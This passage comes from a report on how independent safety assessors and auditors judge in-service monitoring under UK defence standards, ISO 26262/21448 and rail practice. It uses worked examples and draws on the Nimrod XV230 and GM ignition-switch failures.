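The clause is in the chapter on engineering, not the one on safety in service, so it does not directly require monitoring that can find counter-evidence. But the Ministry of Defence lists incidents, accidents and changes in the operating environment as sources of counter-evidence, and says that an incident in service may be a sign that the earlier engineering and safety work was inadequate. An auditor can therefore reasonably apply the same test to monitoring.

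For the brake hoses, the auditor could ask which entry in the workshop's system would show that the assumed leak rate is wrong. If mechanics record every brake repair under one code, whether they replaced a leaking hose or a worn pad, no entry could show this, however many records the system holds.

The Ministry gives special attention to systems such as autonomous vehicles, which may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. The contractor needs to analyse unexpected behaviour to decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. For example, an autonomous vehicle that brakes hard for no obvious reason may have detected a child the observer missed, or mistaken a shadow for a child. An auditor should check how the contractor distinguishes between the two, because a contractor that treats all unexpected behaviour as part of the design will miss counter-evidence.

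### What the auditor does in service

The Safety Management Offices Group sets out a scope of work for each stage of a project. In service, the auditor's role is to monitor whether the system meets its safety requirements and to find weaknesses in earlier work that appear only in use. The main tasks that concern monitoring are:

- review the data in the failure reporting system;
- audit whether the reporting process conforms to standards;
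- monitor corrective action;
- attend the in-service safety committee and comment on updates to the safety case.

The auditor also reviews the safety case report for operation and checks that procedures and training are adequate.

This covers the collection of data, their content and the response to them. But according to the guidance, projects can expect less safety work in service than during development, and may use a smaller audit team. They may even keep the auditor on standby and call only when a safety issue emerges. That saves money but works badly for monitoring, because the project has to notice a problem before the auditor can look for it. If mechanics have stopped reporting leaks, for example, the records will look excellent and the project won't call the auditor.

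The in-service list also omits the manufacturing list's item on examining samples of evidence by methods such as interviews, inspection and independent analysis. A project team that copies the in-service list into a contract would be wise to add this item, since otherwise the auditor might review the failure data without speaking to the mechanics who entered them.

In some sectors, the project team also cannot hire an auditor to examine the safety management of the armed forces who operate the equipment. The auditor then has to obtain failure data through the safety committee, and sees only the data that the committee receives.

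In 2004 the Safety Management Offices Group expected the auditor to help "agree continued tolerability of risks" on that committee. By 2011 DE&S wanted auditors to attend risk meetings as observers and take no part in the decisions. The later advice is better for independence, since an auditor who has agreed that a leak rate is tolerable will find it awkward to challenge that rate a year later.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System* (2021) also sets duties for the Ministry's own project team. The safety case should identify the arrangements on which safety depends, including training, maintenance, incident reporting and safety performance monitoring, and show that they are in place and effective. The team must compare what the equipment achieves with what the team expected. According to the procedure, arrangements that nobody monitors or audits will probably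 decay through "sloppy practice or ignorance".

SMP13 calls for a review of these arrangements when the equipment, its use or the law changes, and on disposal. It also calls for them to be examined during a detailed safety audit or a periodic major review of the safety case. It does not list an accident or a worsening trend as a trigger. Clause 12.2 partly fills this gap by requiring the contractor to review the safety case, though not these arrangements, in light of the data. An auditor might also want to know why the monitoring took so long to reveal the trend.

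### When the project overrules the auditor

The auditor has no veto, so the project team can reject the auditor's advice if the team records why. The contractor can also resist some findings, because the standard obliges it to correct "agreed" non-conformities and other issues from safety audits. If the auditor finds that a yearly review of brake leaks is too infrequent and the contractor disagrees, the finding alone does not oblige the contractor to change the plan.

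Ships were a partial exception in 2004. Before authorising a ship's safety case, a project leader had to obtain an endorsement from an independent audit and resolve any deficiencies. An auditor could therefore delay the project by withholding the endorsement, despite having no formal veto.

The Safety Management Offices Group also describes a process for settling disputes:

1. The auditor and the other side each write a report on the disputed point, and exchange them.
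2. They write a joint report setting out exactly where they agree and disagree.
3. Both present their views at a hearing, usually lasting half a day, chaired by someone from the Ministry's safety management office for that sector.
4. Each makes a final written submission.
5. The office gives written advice.

The advice does not bind the project team, which remains responsible for the decision. In 2004 only the office for land systems offered this service. Even so, the joint report suits disputes about monitoring, because later data may show who was right. If the contractor records that it expects at most six leaks a year and 12 occur, it will find it hard to claim that it expected 12 all along.

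According to the Safety Management Offices Group, an auditor who spots a serious problem has a right and a duty to report it to the project team or the contractor, even if the contract does not cover the subject. DE&S adds that the auditor should log every issue and how the project dealt with it. If an accident happens later, the log will show whether anyone had raised the problem.

### Nimrod XV230

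On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had either overflowed during the refuelling or leaked from a pipe or coupling, then ignited on an exposed section of hot-air duct.

Changes to an old design had increased the danger. After the Nimrod entered service, engineers extended the hot-air ducting to supply an extra cooling system, and added air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War in 1982. Under the current standard, a contractor must update the hazard analysis as necessary after every change. Anyone analysing these modifications together would have had to consider what would happen if fuel reached the duct.

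Nimrod service records contained plenty of evidence against the claim that the aircraft was safe. Nimrods had a long history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this incident should have alerted the organisations involved. Instead, people had tended to treat such incidents as one-offs without looking for a pattern, and nobody had used the records to test the safety claim.

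BAE Systems was responsible for preparing the Nimrod's safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weak evidence against a rare fire, because a fleet can have fuel leaks and hot ducts for decades before leaking fuel touches a hot duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

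The Ministry's project team had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role. It did not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check the work properly, yet it supported the safety case. It also failed to make sure BAE Systems had assessed the risks appropriately and given evidence of how it would control them.

A lack of guidance does not explain this. The Safety Management Offices Group published its scopes of work in June 2004, before the project team accepted the Nimrod safety case. They called for auditors to review documents and carry out independent analysis. For equipment near the end of its life, however, the same guidance suggested that a limited audit by one person would probably be enough. That advice suits a simple system with a good record but is dangerous for an ageing, heavily modified aircraft,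 whose service history may contain the best evidence that the original design assumptions no longer hold.

After the accident, DE&S set up a working group to review its safety management. The group found that the roles, independence and involvement of safety auditors were inconsistent, and that usually nobody analysed their findings for lessons other projects could use. DE&S then surveyed its projects and in 2011 published model documents for hiring auditors. These require written terms of reference, so that everyone understands what the auditor will do and the limits of that work. DE&S describes the need for such terms of reference as a key finding of Haddon-Cave's review.

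The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying. It later established the Defence Safety Authority, which it describes as an independent body that regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents. A defence auditor with an unresolved concern about aircraft monitoring can now take it to a regulator, an option that did not exist when the 1991 standard was written.

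The person who accepts the risk has changed too. In 2004 the "duty holder" for a piece of equipment was normally the leader of the team that bought it. Under SMP13, the duty holder, who makes the final decision on whether the equipment's risks are acceptable, is likely to belong to the front-line command that uses it. In the vehicle example, the duty holder would command the soldiers who drive the vehicles and could order them to report every leak.

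## How does an automotive assessor judge field monitoring under ISO 26262?

The automotive assessor gives a verdict before series production starts, when through-life monitoring, which carmakers call "field monitoring", is only a plan. ISO 26262 gives the assessor no ongoing role once the cars are on the road. An assessor normally returns only when the manufacturer changes the product.

Suppose a carmaker is about to sell 400,000 cars with electric power steering. A sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and a motor adds force. A faulty sensor could make the motor steer the car by itself, so the design has two sensors and switches the motor off if they disagree. The driver is left with heavy steering and a warning lamp. The safety case assumes that the sensors disagree once in 10 million hours of driving. If owners drive each car for 300 hours a year, the fleet's total is 120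 million hours a year, in which there should be about 12 disagreements.

### The 2018 edition and its successor

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from December 2018. It exempts systems that were already in production or development when it was published, but covers later alterations to them, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018). Part 2 deals with safety management and Part 7 with production, operation, service and decommissioning. The full text is available only for purchase, so the clause numbers and wording below come mainly from a training course, Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019).

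A third edition of ISO 26262 is being drafted. Work on Part 7 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN. ISO's catalogue entry for the new version, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, lists a working draft on which the comment period has closed. Part 1, the vocabulary, reached the same stage in March 2026. In January 2024, the testing company UL Solutions told readers of *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) not to expect publication until 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because working drafts come early in ISO's process.

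### Reviews, audits and assessments

ISO 26262 defines three kinds of independent check, called "confirmation measures". A confirmation review examines a single document, such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit checks the process. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the product achieves functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics.

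For the steering, a reviewer would check that the hazard analysis includes the motor turning the wheel against the driver. The assessor would ask whether comparing two sensors is enough protection, given that both might fail in the same way.

In *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, Kugler Maag Cie, a German firm that sells such assessments, expects the assessor to understand and evaluate the technical solution itself. The same person often does the confirmation reviews, because an assessor already has the necessary independence.

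Omnex lists nine types of document that need a confirmation review, including the safety plan, the safety analyses and the safety case. The list does not include the service plan or the instructions for observing cars in the field. So unless the safety case covers monitoring, it gets independent scrutiny only if the auditor or assessor decides to look at it.

### How independence rises with the risk

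The required independence depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers derive the level from how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could stay in control. A fault that makes the steering motor turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed would normally be rated D.

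| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | Different department or organisation | Different department or organisation | Different department or organisation | Different department or organisation |
| Review of the safety case | Recommended; different person | Different person | Different team | Different department or organisation |
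| Functional safety audit | No requirement | Recommended; different person | Different team | Different department or organisation |
| Functional safety assessment | No requirement | Recommended; different person | Different team | Different department or organisation |

Omnex reproduces these levels from Part 2, and Kugler Maag Cie gives the same ones for the assessment. A "different team" means people who do not report to the same direct superior. For ASIL D, the assessor must come from a department whose management, resources and authority to release the product are independent of the department that did the work. An employee of the carmaker can therefore assess even systems rated ASIL D, the highest level.

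Kugler Maag Cie adds that nobody may give the assessor instructions, and that payment must not depend on a positive report. The standard requires the assessor to be competent but does not require a certificate or accreditation of the assessor's company.

The hazard analysis needs the most independent reviewer at every ASIL because it sets the ASIL for everything else. Omnex warns that an engineer can get a lower ASIL than the hazard warrants by splitting "motorway driving" into dozens of narrow scenarios, each so rare that its rating drops. If the result is ASIL A, the standard does not require an assessment.

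Field data can test these ratings too, but only if the monitoring plan tracks how cars are used as well as which parts break. In Omnex's examples, a car has a trailer attached for less than 1% of its operating time. If many of a model's buyers tow horses every weekend, that figure is too low for the model, and a hazard that arises only when towing may need a higher ASIL.

### The verdicts

In the assessment report, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. According to Kugler Maag Cie, acceptance means that the product meets the objectives of ISO 26262 unconditionally. Conditional acceptance means that the assessor believes the product is safe only under certain conditions. An assessor who is not convinced recommends rejection, and the developer must then make corrections and have the assessment repeated.

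Conditional acceptance can leave a weakness in the monitoring uncorrected, though an assessor may be drawn to it because the product itself may be fine. The assessor of the steering, for example, might accept it on condition that the carmaker gives dealers a fault code for disagreeing sensors. In Omnex's wording, the corrective actions after a conditional acceptance "should" be carried out, which in a standard marks a recommendation, while those after a rejection "shall" be initiated. If the code is still missing a year after the first sale, no further assessment is due that would reveal this. The assessor can reduce the risk by naming a date and a responsible person in the condition, or by withholding acceptance until the code exists.

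Kugler Maag Cie points out that the assessment report is a recommendation, not a safety certificate for the product. The manufacturer decides whether to start production. Part 2 allows production to start only if there is sufficient evidence for confidence in functional safety, and the person responsible for the release must sign by name.

### What Parts 2 and 7 require after release

Clause 7.4.2 of Part 2 requires the manufacturer to appoint people responsible for maintaining functional safety in production, operation, service and decommissioning, and to run processes for this purpose. A note lists field monitoring among these processes and refers to Part 7. ISO treats notes as guidance, not requirements, so an assessor who wants to insist on monitoring should cite Part 7.

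Part 7 is short. The contents list in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) gives about two pages to planning for operation, service and decommissioning, and two more to the work itself. From the planning, the manufacturer has to produce the safety-related content of several documents:

- the service plan and the instructions for workshops;
- the information for the car's user;
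- the instructions for decommissioning and for rescue services.

Workshop instructions, the user's handbook and decommissioning instructions can each inform people of assumptions in the safety case that they have to act on. For the steering, the workshop instructions might direct mechanics to replace both sensors together, and the handbook should explain what the warning lamp means. The decommissioning instructions could stop a scrapyard from selling a worn sensor unit as a spare.

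The field observation instructions are the main document on monitoring. Omnex lists them as the output of the clause on operation, which takes the signed release report as an input. Read literally, this means a manufacturer need not have written the instructions by the time the assessor finishes. But Part 2 has planning for operation start much earlier, during system development, so the assessor can reasonably ask for a draft.

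ISO 26262 leaves much of the content of these instructions to the manufacturer. For cars with machine-learning components, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposes that the instructions specify which data the manufacturer will process, when and how often, and who will do it. It also proposes that they include a way to detect an outdated model, such as flagging inputs unlike those in its training data. The instructions for the steering system need the same details, except those about models.

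### Closing a safety anomaly

The 2018 edition added rules on safety anomalies, which are conditions that differ from what engineers expected and could lead to harm. An example would be a cluster of disagreeing sensors in one batch of cars. Under clause 5.4.3 of Part 2, the organisation must tell the people responsible for functional safety about each anomaly, then analyse and resolve it in good time.

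The organisation can close an anomaly either by putting a safety measure in place and verifying that it works, or by concluding that the anomaly is not an unreasonable risk and recording why. In both cases, somebody has to review the reasoning. The organisation escalates any anomaly that stays open to whoever is responsible for functional safety, such as the project manager during development.

The second way deserves more suspicion, because it costs nothing and leaves the product unchanged. The carmaker might find 60 disagreements in a year instead of 12 and close the anomaly because the motor switched off safely every time. But the chance of both sensors failing together depends partly on how often one fails. If single failures are five times as common as the safety case assumed, the calculation for double failures is also wrong. An assessor could spot this, but the standard only says that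 reviewing the reasoning can be part of an assessment, and there may not be another assessment after production has started.

A supplier may hold part of the evidence. Analog Devices' *Field monitoring and the continuous pursuit of functional safety* describes how the chipmaker uses returned parts to find risks, and how the findings can update the failure analyses it reuses in new designs. The company says its safety office, which is independent of its business units, analyses returned parts and market incidents such as recalls. This is the company's own account, but it shows what an assessor could ask other suppliers about.

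### What the assessor can judge before production

According to 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated Chinese engineering article, an ISO 26262 assessor reviews whether safety measures are suitable and effective, but only where this can be assessed during development. No one can assess at that stage whether dealers will report faults.

The assessor can still find out whether the plan could work. They can check whether the car stores a record when the sensors disagree, or only lights a lamp that goes out when the driver restarts the engine. They can also check whether a dealer's computer can read that record, and whether it reaches an engineer who knows that the safety case assumes 12 disagreements a year. Many owners switch to independent garages once the warranty runs out, so a plan based on warranty claims will miss data from those cars just as their parts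 begin to age.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), on supporting processes, lists in its contents a clause on agreements between customer and supplier for production, operation, service and decommissioning. The assessor can read the agreement for the steering and check whether the supplier must report failures it sees in other carmakers' vehicles.

Part 2 requires organisations to learn from field experience with other products, so the assessor can ask for a few real failures of an earlier model's steering system and check what the company did about them. Part 8 also lets a manufacturer leave out some safety work if a long enough service history supports a "proven in use" argument. Poor monitoring makes that argument look stronger, because unreported failures do not appear in the history. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle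 Software* (2026) notes that assessors often have to work with operating records that lack detail, which limits the claims they can justify.

The assessor has little time to check any of this. Kugler Maag Cie recommends reading the main documents first, then interviewing the developers about each part of the standard. It admits that assessors cannot check documents and software as carefully as the developers' own reviews and tests should. It also advises starting early, with up to three interim assessments for a new product. Early assessment suits monitoring because, if the car needs extra memory to store sensor faults, the carmaker can add it cheaply during design but hardly at all once the factory is running.

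### When a change brings the assessor back

For ASIL C and D, every release for production needs a positive assessment report. If the carmaker later changes the steering software, it must first carry out an impact analysis, which covers what has changed in the design, implementation or environment, the effect on safety, and the safety work to repeat. According to Omnex's table, someone from a different department or organisation must review the analysis, whatever the ASIL.

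The amount of new assessment depends on the change. Kugler Maag Cie considers a single final assessment enough when engineers only adapt an existing product to a new vehicle. If they modify the product's functions but keep its safety concept, the company suggests one or two interim assessments before the final one.

Part 2 also counts a modified environment as a change. For example, the carmaker might start selling the same car in a country with much rougher roads, where vibration loosens the sensors. The assumptions about the steering might then no longer hold.

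A trend in the field data, by contrast, does not reopen the assessment by itself. Someone at the manufacturer has to treat it as an anomaly and decide that it calls for a change. If the manufacturer dismisses the trend, there is no new release and the assessor does not return. Any further independent review of the safety case therefore depends on monitoring that the manufacturer runs.

Version records become important when the assessor does return. At release, the manufacturer must record which hardware, software and calibration data it has approved. Kugler Maag Cie finds that companies often have major problems tracking versions, and tells assessors to check that test results belong to the version being released. Field data also need to be matched to a version. If half the cars have received a software update and the fault reports do not record which version each car had, nobody can tell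 whether the update helped.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Suppose the carmaker adds a lane-keeping function, in which a camera detects the lane markings and a motor steers the car between them. On a repaired road, the camera mistakes a shiny strip of tar for a lane marking, and the car drifts towards the verge. The camera, the computer and the motor have all worked as designed, so even a perfect ISO 26262 assessment would not have covered this hazard.

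ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that performs inadequately or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for weaknesses in the function and for the conditions that trigger them, such as tar strips in low sun. They improve the function where necessary, test it and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument supports a separate recommendation for release.

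ISO 21448 requires more than ISO 26262 once the cars are in use. The manufacturer must define a field monitoring process before release and run it throughout the operation phase (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes monitoring how accurate the release estimate of remaining risk is. For example, a carmaker that estimated one misread marking per million kilometres would have to find out the actual rate.

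Camera misreadings are much harder to count than broken sensors. Two sensors that disagree can trigger a fault code, but when a camera misreads the road, the car registers no error and produces no code. The manufacturer has to look for indirect signs, such as drivers pulling the wheel back. Storage, wireless bandwidth and privacy limit how much of this data it can collect from customers' cars. For more highly automated vehicles, ISO 21448 may call for a dedicated data recorder.

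*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes monitoring for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car itself under certain conditions. It gives several reasons to monitor the fleet: developers may have overlooked a hazard, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and traffic may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars. In one example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a safe state because it cannot continue. The paper reports that the fleet is operating within expected norms, but this is the judgement of people describing their own framework. An assessor should also ask what the team would miss, since a car that mistakes tar for a lane marking, for example, has no reason to begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

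### Recall authorities and the GM ignition switch

Government authorities check vehicles independently of any assessor the manufacturer chooses. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, they test vehicles already on the market against the requirements that applied at approval, according to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024). For automated driving systems, EU rules add in-service monitoring and reporting to check, using data from the road, whether the system is still safe. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from owners and reports from manufacturers, and can order a recall.

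These checks can fail even when the reports exist. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and similar cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by GM's board, investigated the delay and reported in 2014. GM had known for about a decade that the cars could stall while moving, but its staff had classed this as a customer convenience issue, not a safety one. Other GM staff were looking into crashes in which the airbags had not inflated, but for years the two groups did not connect the problems, partly because the people dealing with the stalls did not realise that the switch also cut off the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and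 GM had a copy on file. NHTSA considered investigating the airbags that year but decided not to because it saw no clear trend.

In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger version of the switch without giving it a new part number, which made the cause of the airbag failures harder to find. Investigators later noticed that newer cars had fewer failures, but they found no recorded change that could explain the difference.

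GM designed these cars before the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, so no assessor had passed them under that standard. But the same mistake could happen with the steering in the example. A dealer might record "heavy steering" as a comfort complaint while a different department investigates crashes in which cars left the road. An assessor can ask the carmaker to show who would see both kinds of report, and whether that person knows that heavy steering can mean a failed sensor.

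## What evidence shows that monitoring supports the safety argument?

What an assessor can find out about monitoring depends on the terms of the job, which differ between the three regimes.

| | Rail assessor | Defence auditor | Automotive assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment? | Usually the project | The Ministry of Defence, if it wants an auditor | The manufacturer or supplier developing the product |
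| What access does the assessor have? | The safety case and supporting documents; anything more depends on the contract | "Reasonable access" to the contractor's information set; other organisations only if the contract provides for it | The developer's safety documents, and interviews with the developers |
| When does the verdict fall? | Before the railway accepts the system | At each stage of the project, possibly including service | Before release for production |
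| Does the assessor see service data? | Rarely, except from the same product on another railway | Yes, if the auditor stays on | Usually only from earlier products |
| What form does the verdict take? | A report on whether the system meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose | A report giving an opinion on the safety case | A report recommending acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection |
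| Who may overrule it? | The railway, which decides whether to accept the system | The Ministry's project team, which should record why | The manufacturer decides on release, but needs a positive report at ASIL C and D |

### Does only the defence role continue into service?

Of the three regimes, only defence appears to have guidance that gives the assessor work once a system is in service. The Safety Management Offices Group set out that work in 2004. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Auditor Services* (2016) still covers scoping the auditor's work by phase as one of its main topics.

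The Ministry of Defence need not appoint a defence auditor, and the 2004 guidance lets a project keep the auditor on standby once the equipment is in use. SMP13, the Ministry's procedure for project teams, lists an audit of the in-service safety arrangements as "self/peer/independent as required", so a team could decide that auditing itself is enough.

Some parts of defence are stricter. A UK Ministry of Defence contract document covering air traffic management equipment cites a rule that the team leader must have all relevant safety cases independently audited. But the rule describes an audit "against the safety plan", so an auditor might comply by checking that people did the planned work, without analysing any failure data.

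So a defence auditor can stay on, but it is unclear how many projects keep one active throughout service.

An auditor who stays with a project from design into service needs to look for evidence in different places over time. According to model contract wording on the IET's website, the balance of attention between the organisations involved will change as the project proceeds. The contractor has most of the evidence during design, but much of it is in the users' workshops and logbooks once the system is in service.

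### Which claims depend on monitoring

Froome's safety argument has four parts: the requirements capture what "safe" means, the system meets them, safe working and good safety management will keep the system safe over its lifetime, and the assumptions are valid. Most claims that depend on monitoring come under lifetime safety or the assumptions.

The Safety Management Offices Group develops the same argument in a set of diagrams, one for each phase of a project. The group uses the failure reporting system as evidence that the armed forces manage safety adequately when they operate the equipment, which is part of the claim about lifetime safety. The diagrams list the assumptions separately, and the top-level claim is only that the equipment is adequately safe "in the operating context defined by the assumptions". If an assumption turns out to be false, the argument may still be logically sound,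 but it doesn't describe the system in use.

The group's list of in-service tasks has an item for reviewing failure data but none for checking the assumptions. Its list for the manufacturing phase does include checking for changes to the description of the system and its operating environment. In service, the auditor still reviews the safety case report for correctness, which could cover the assumptions. But an auditor who only works through the in-service list could read every failure report without checking whether the equipment is still used in the conditions the safety case describes.

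### An example with 200 trackside units

Suppose a railway has 200 trackside units. Each one reports to the signalling system whether a set of points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) is locked in position. If a unit reports "locked" when the points are loose, a train could derail. The supplier claims that a unit fails this way at most once per million hours.

Each unit runs for 8,000 hours a year, so the 200 units together run for 1.6 million hours a year. If the claim is true, the railway should expect no more than 1.6 dangerous failures a year on average, or eight in five years.

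The supplier calculated the failure rate from data on the unit's components, assuming that the trackside cabinets stay below 50°C. A dangerous failure causes no symptom as long as the points lock properly, so technicians test every unit every three months. They stop the points from locking by putting a metal gauge in the gap between the rails, then check that the unit does not report "locked".

The failure rate falls under Froome's claim that the system meets its requirements. An assessor can check the supplier's calculation of the rate before the system enters service, and Froome notes that assessors sometimes make their own reliability estimates to do this. But a correct calculation could still give the wrong rate if the cabinets get too hot. Even if the rate is right, the railway relies on technicians to find the units that fail. So the evidence for the failure rate has to include service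 data on temperatures and tests as well as on failures.

### From the claim to the action

Monitoring supports the claimed failure rate only if the railway would detect an error in that rate and respond to it. An assessor can check this by tracing the claim to an observable sign that it is false, then to a data source, a threshold, a named owner, a response deadline, and a record of the action taken.

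Def Stan 00-56 covers much of this chain, from collecting data to carrying out the agreed action. But the Ministry of Defence sets no numerical threshold or deadline in its clauses on in-service data and remedial action, so an assessor has to look for both in each system's plans.

The claim should appear in the safety case in a form that data could contradict, such as "at most one dangerous failure per million hours" rather than "highly reliable". The assessor should then look for the same claim in the monitoring plan. If the plan is only to track "unit failures", the data will mix dangerous failures with safe ones, in which a unit reports locked points as unlocked and trains stop unnecessarily. If safe failures are much more common, a rise in dangerous ones could go unnoticed.

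The fault is visible when a unit reports "locked" while the gauge is in the gap. A written test instruction shows that technicians know what to look for. Assessors can also usefully ask for the results of a trial in which someone installed a unit with a known fault and the test found it. The signallers' written procedure on the Cambrian line would have failed such a trial. A unit's self-test is weak evidence if one fault could disable both.

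The data come from the technicians' test records and a log of running hours. According to Froome, the assessor reviewing the contractual safety requirements should check that the project has contracted for the evidence later safety arguments are likely to need. Here, the contract should require the maintenance company to pass on every test result. A report of "no failures" is weak evidence unless it gives the number of tests. Testing 200 units four times a year gives 800 tests a year, and finding no failures in 800 tests is much stronger evidence than finding none in 90.

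The threshold is the number of failures at which somebody has to act. The assessor should look for a dated document that derives this number from the claimed failure rate, and compare its date with the dates of the failures. If a railway raised the threshold from three failures a year to five in the same month as the third failure, it may have had a good reason, but the assessor should ask to see it. "Any adverse trend" is a weak threshold because people can disagree about whether there is one. A precise threshold may still be badly chosen, and the assessor can check this by calculation.

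For the owner, the assessor can start with the RACI chart, which the Ministry's project teams use to show who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. A chart that names nobody as accountable, or names someone who has left, is a bad sign. Def Stan 00-56 also requires the contractor to show that the people responsible for safety have enough authority. In the example, the assessor could ask whether the owner can take a set of points out of use or has to persuade an operations manager first.

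The best evidence that an indicator's owner looks at the data is a record of them using it, such as minutes in which they discuss the latest figures or an email asking why a depot's results are late. The owner's name on a chart does not prove this. If the railway displays the failure count on a dashboard but has no record of anyone reviewing it, the assessor should assume that nobody does.

The time allowed for responding to a fault should reflect the danger. With a test every three months, a dangerous failure will go unnoticed for about six weeks on average. If 100 trains a day use the points, about 4,500 trains will have passed before anyone begins to respond. The railway therefore needs one deadline for making the points safe, which might be immediate, and a longer one for finding the cause. The evidence is a record of when the technician found the fault, when the owner heard about it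 and when each action took place. An assessor cannot check these times against a deadline such as "as soon as practicable".

The record of action should state what people found, what they decided and whether it worked. As a common-sense test, an engineer who wasn't there should be able to understand from the record why the railway closed the case. "No fault found" may be a good result if the record describes the tests and the conditions they were done in. It means very little if the unit fails only in hot weather and the workshop tested it at 20°C. If somebody closed an alarm without any analysis, there is no evidence that the monitoring worked, even though the alarm did.

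The Safety Management Offices Group expects auditors to be able to check interview statements against observation, measurements and records. It also expects them to verify that any actions arising from the audit are properly completed. If an assessor of the trackside units hears that the railway has replaced a batch of faulty parts, they can check by going to a cabinet and reading the serial number.

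The record should also show that the new information reached the people who need it. The Ministry describes several documents for different readers, including a safety case report for those accountable for buying the equipment and a shorter "command summary" for those accountable for it in service. If a contractor corrects a failure rate only in the safety case report, the commander using the equipment may keep relying on the old figure.

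### What the file can contain before service

A rail or automotive assessor usually has to judge the chain before any failures have occurred that could be traced through it. The file can contain the claim, the test instruction, the data agreement, the threshold, the owner's name and the deadlines, but not a record of action taken on this system in service.

The assessor can at least check that the plan is ready to run. In SMP13, the Ministry suggests asking whether the training courses are available and match the requirements in the safety case, and whether the first users and maintainers have had their training. It also suggests checking that somebody has approved and issued the manuals and published any limits on operation. For the trackside units, the assessor could ask whether each depot has the gauges and whether the technicians have practised with them.

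An assessor could get more evidence from a rehearsal, by watching a technician test a unit with a known fault and then following the report to see whether it reaches the owner within the time allowed. The Safety Management Offices Group lists witnessing as a technique for auditors. A rehearsal could reveal that the report form has no box for a dangerous failure, but it would not show that technicians will still do the test carefully in ten years.

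### An adequate file and an inadequate one

Suppose three units fail the gauge test during the first year of service. An assessor might receive either of these files about them.

| Link | Adequate file | Inadequate file |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The safety case and the monitoring plan both give a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, with cabinets below 50°C | The monitoring plan says that units should "remain reliable" |
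| Sign | A unit reports "locked" with the gauge in place, or a cabinet exceeds 50°C | A unit is out of order |
| Data | Results of 792 of the 800 tests due, reasons for the eight missing ones, running hours and cabinet temperatures | A quarterly summary giving 99.9% availability |
| Threshold | Analyse every dangerous failure, and review the claimed rate after three in 12 months | Act on "any adverse trend" |
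| Owner | A named reliability engineer and a deputy, with authority to take points out of use | "Maintenance department" |
| Time allowed | Points out of use at once, owner told the same day, cause reported within 30 days | "As soon as practicable" |
| Record | Three failure analyses, minutes of the review, and a corrected safety case | Three job cards marked "unit replaced, tested OK" |

In the adequate file, the third failure triggers a review. Three failures in a year do not prove that the claimed rate is wrong, because a fleet that averages 1.6 a year will sometimes have three. But the analyses show that heat had damaged a relay in two of the units. Both came from south-facing cabinets that had reached 58°C in July, according to the temperature log. The railway fits sunshades to every south-facing cabinet, and the supplier adds them to the safety case as a condition of use. The following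 summer, cabinet temperatures stay below 50°C.

The assessor can follow these failures from the technician's test to the corrected safety case. The monitoring showed that an assumption was false, even though the failure count alone was too little to establish whether the rate was too high. The assessor should still ask about the eight missing tests, because if they all involve hard-to-reach units, technicians may be avoiding those units every quarter.

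In the inadequate file, the technicians sensibly found and replaced each faulty unit and got the trains moving. But the entry "unit replaced" does not show that the failure was dangerous, and nobody told the repair workshop why the units had come back. The cabinets are still too hot, so the replacement units may fail in the same way. An auditor checking only whether the technicians carried out the tests might miss these problems.

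The availability figure provides almost no evidence about the claim. A unit that wrongly reports "locked" does not stop any trains, so the railway counts it as available until a technician happens to test it. Availability could remain close to 99.9% even with 30 dangerous failures a year instead of three.

The assessor can conclude from the inadequate file only that the railway has no service evidence for the claimed failure rate, not that the units fail too often. The railway may still be able to recover some evidence if the repair workshop has kept the three units.

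## How do assessors reach a judgement from a sample?

After five years in service, the 200 trackside units would have produced about 4,000 gauge-test results and, say, 300 fault records. An assessor with two weeks for the job cannot read them all and also visit the depots and interview the technicians. The assessor has to choose which records to read, and then decide what to infer from them about the rest.

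### The working method on European railways

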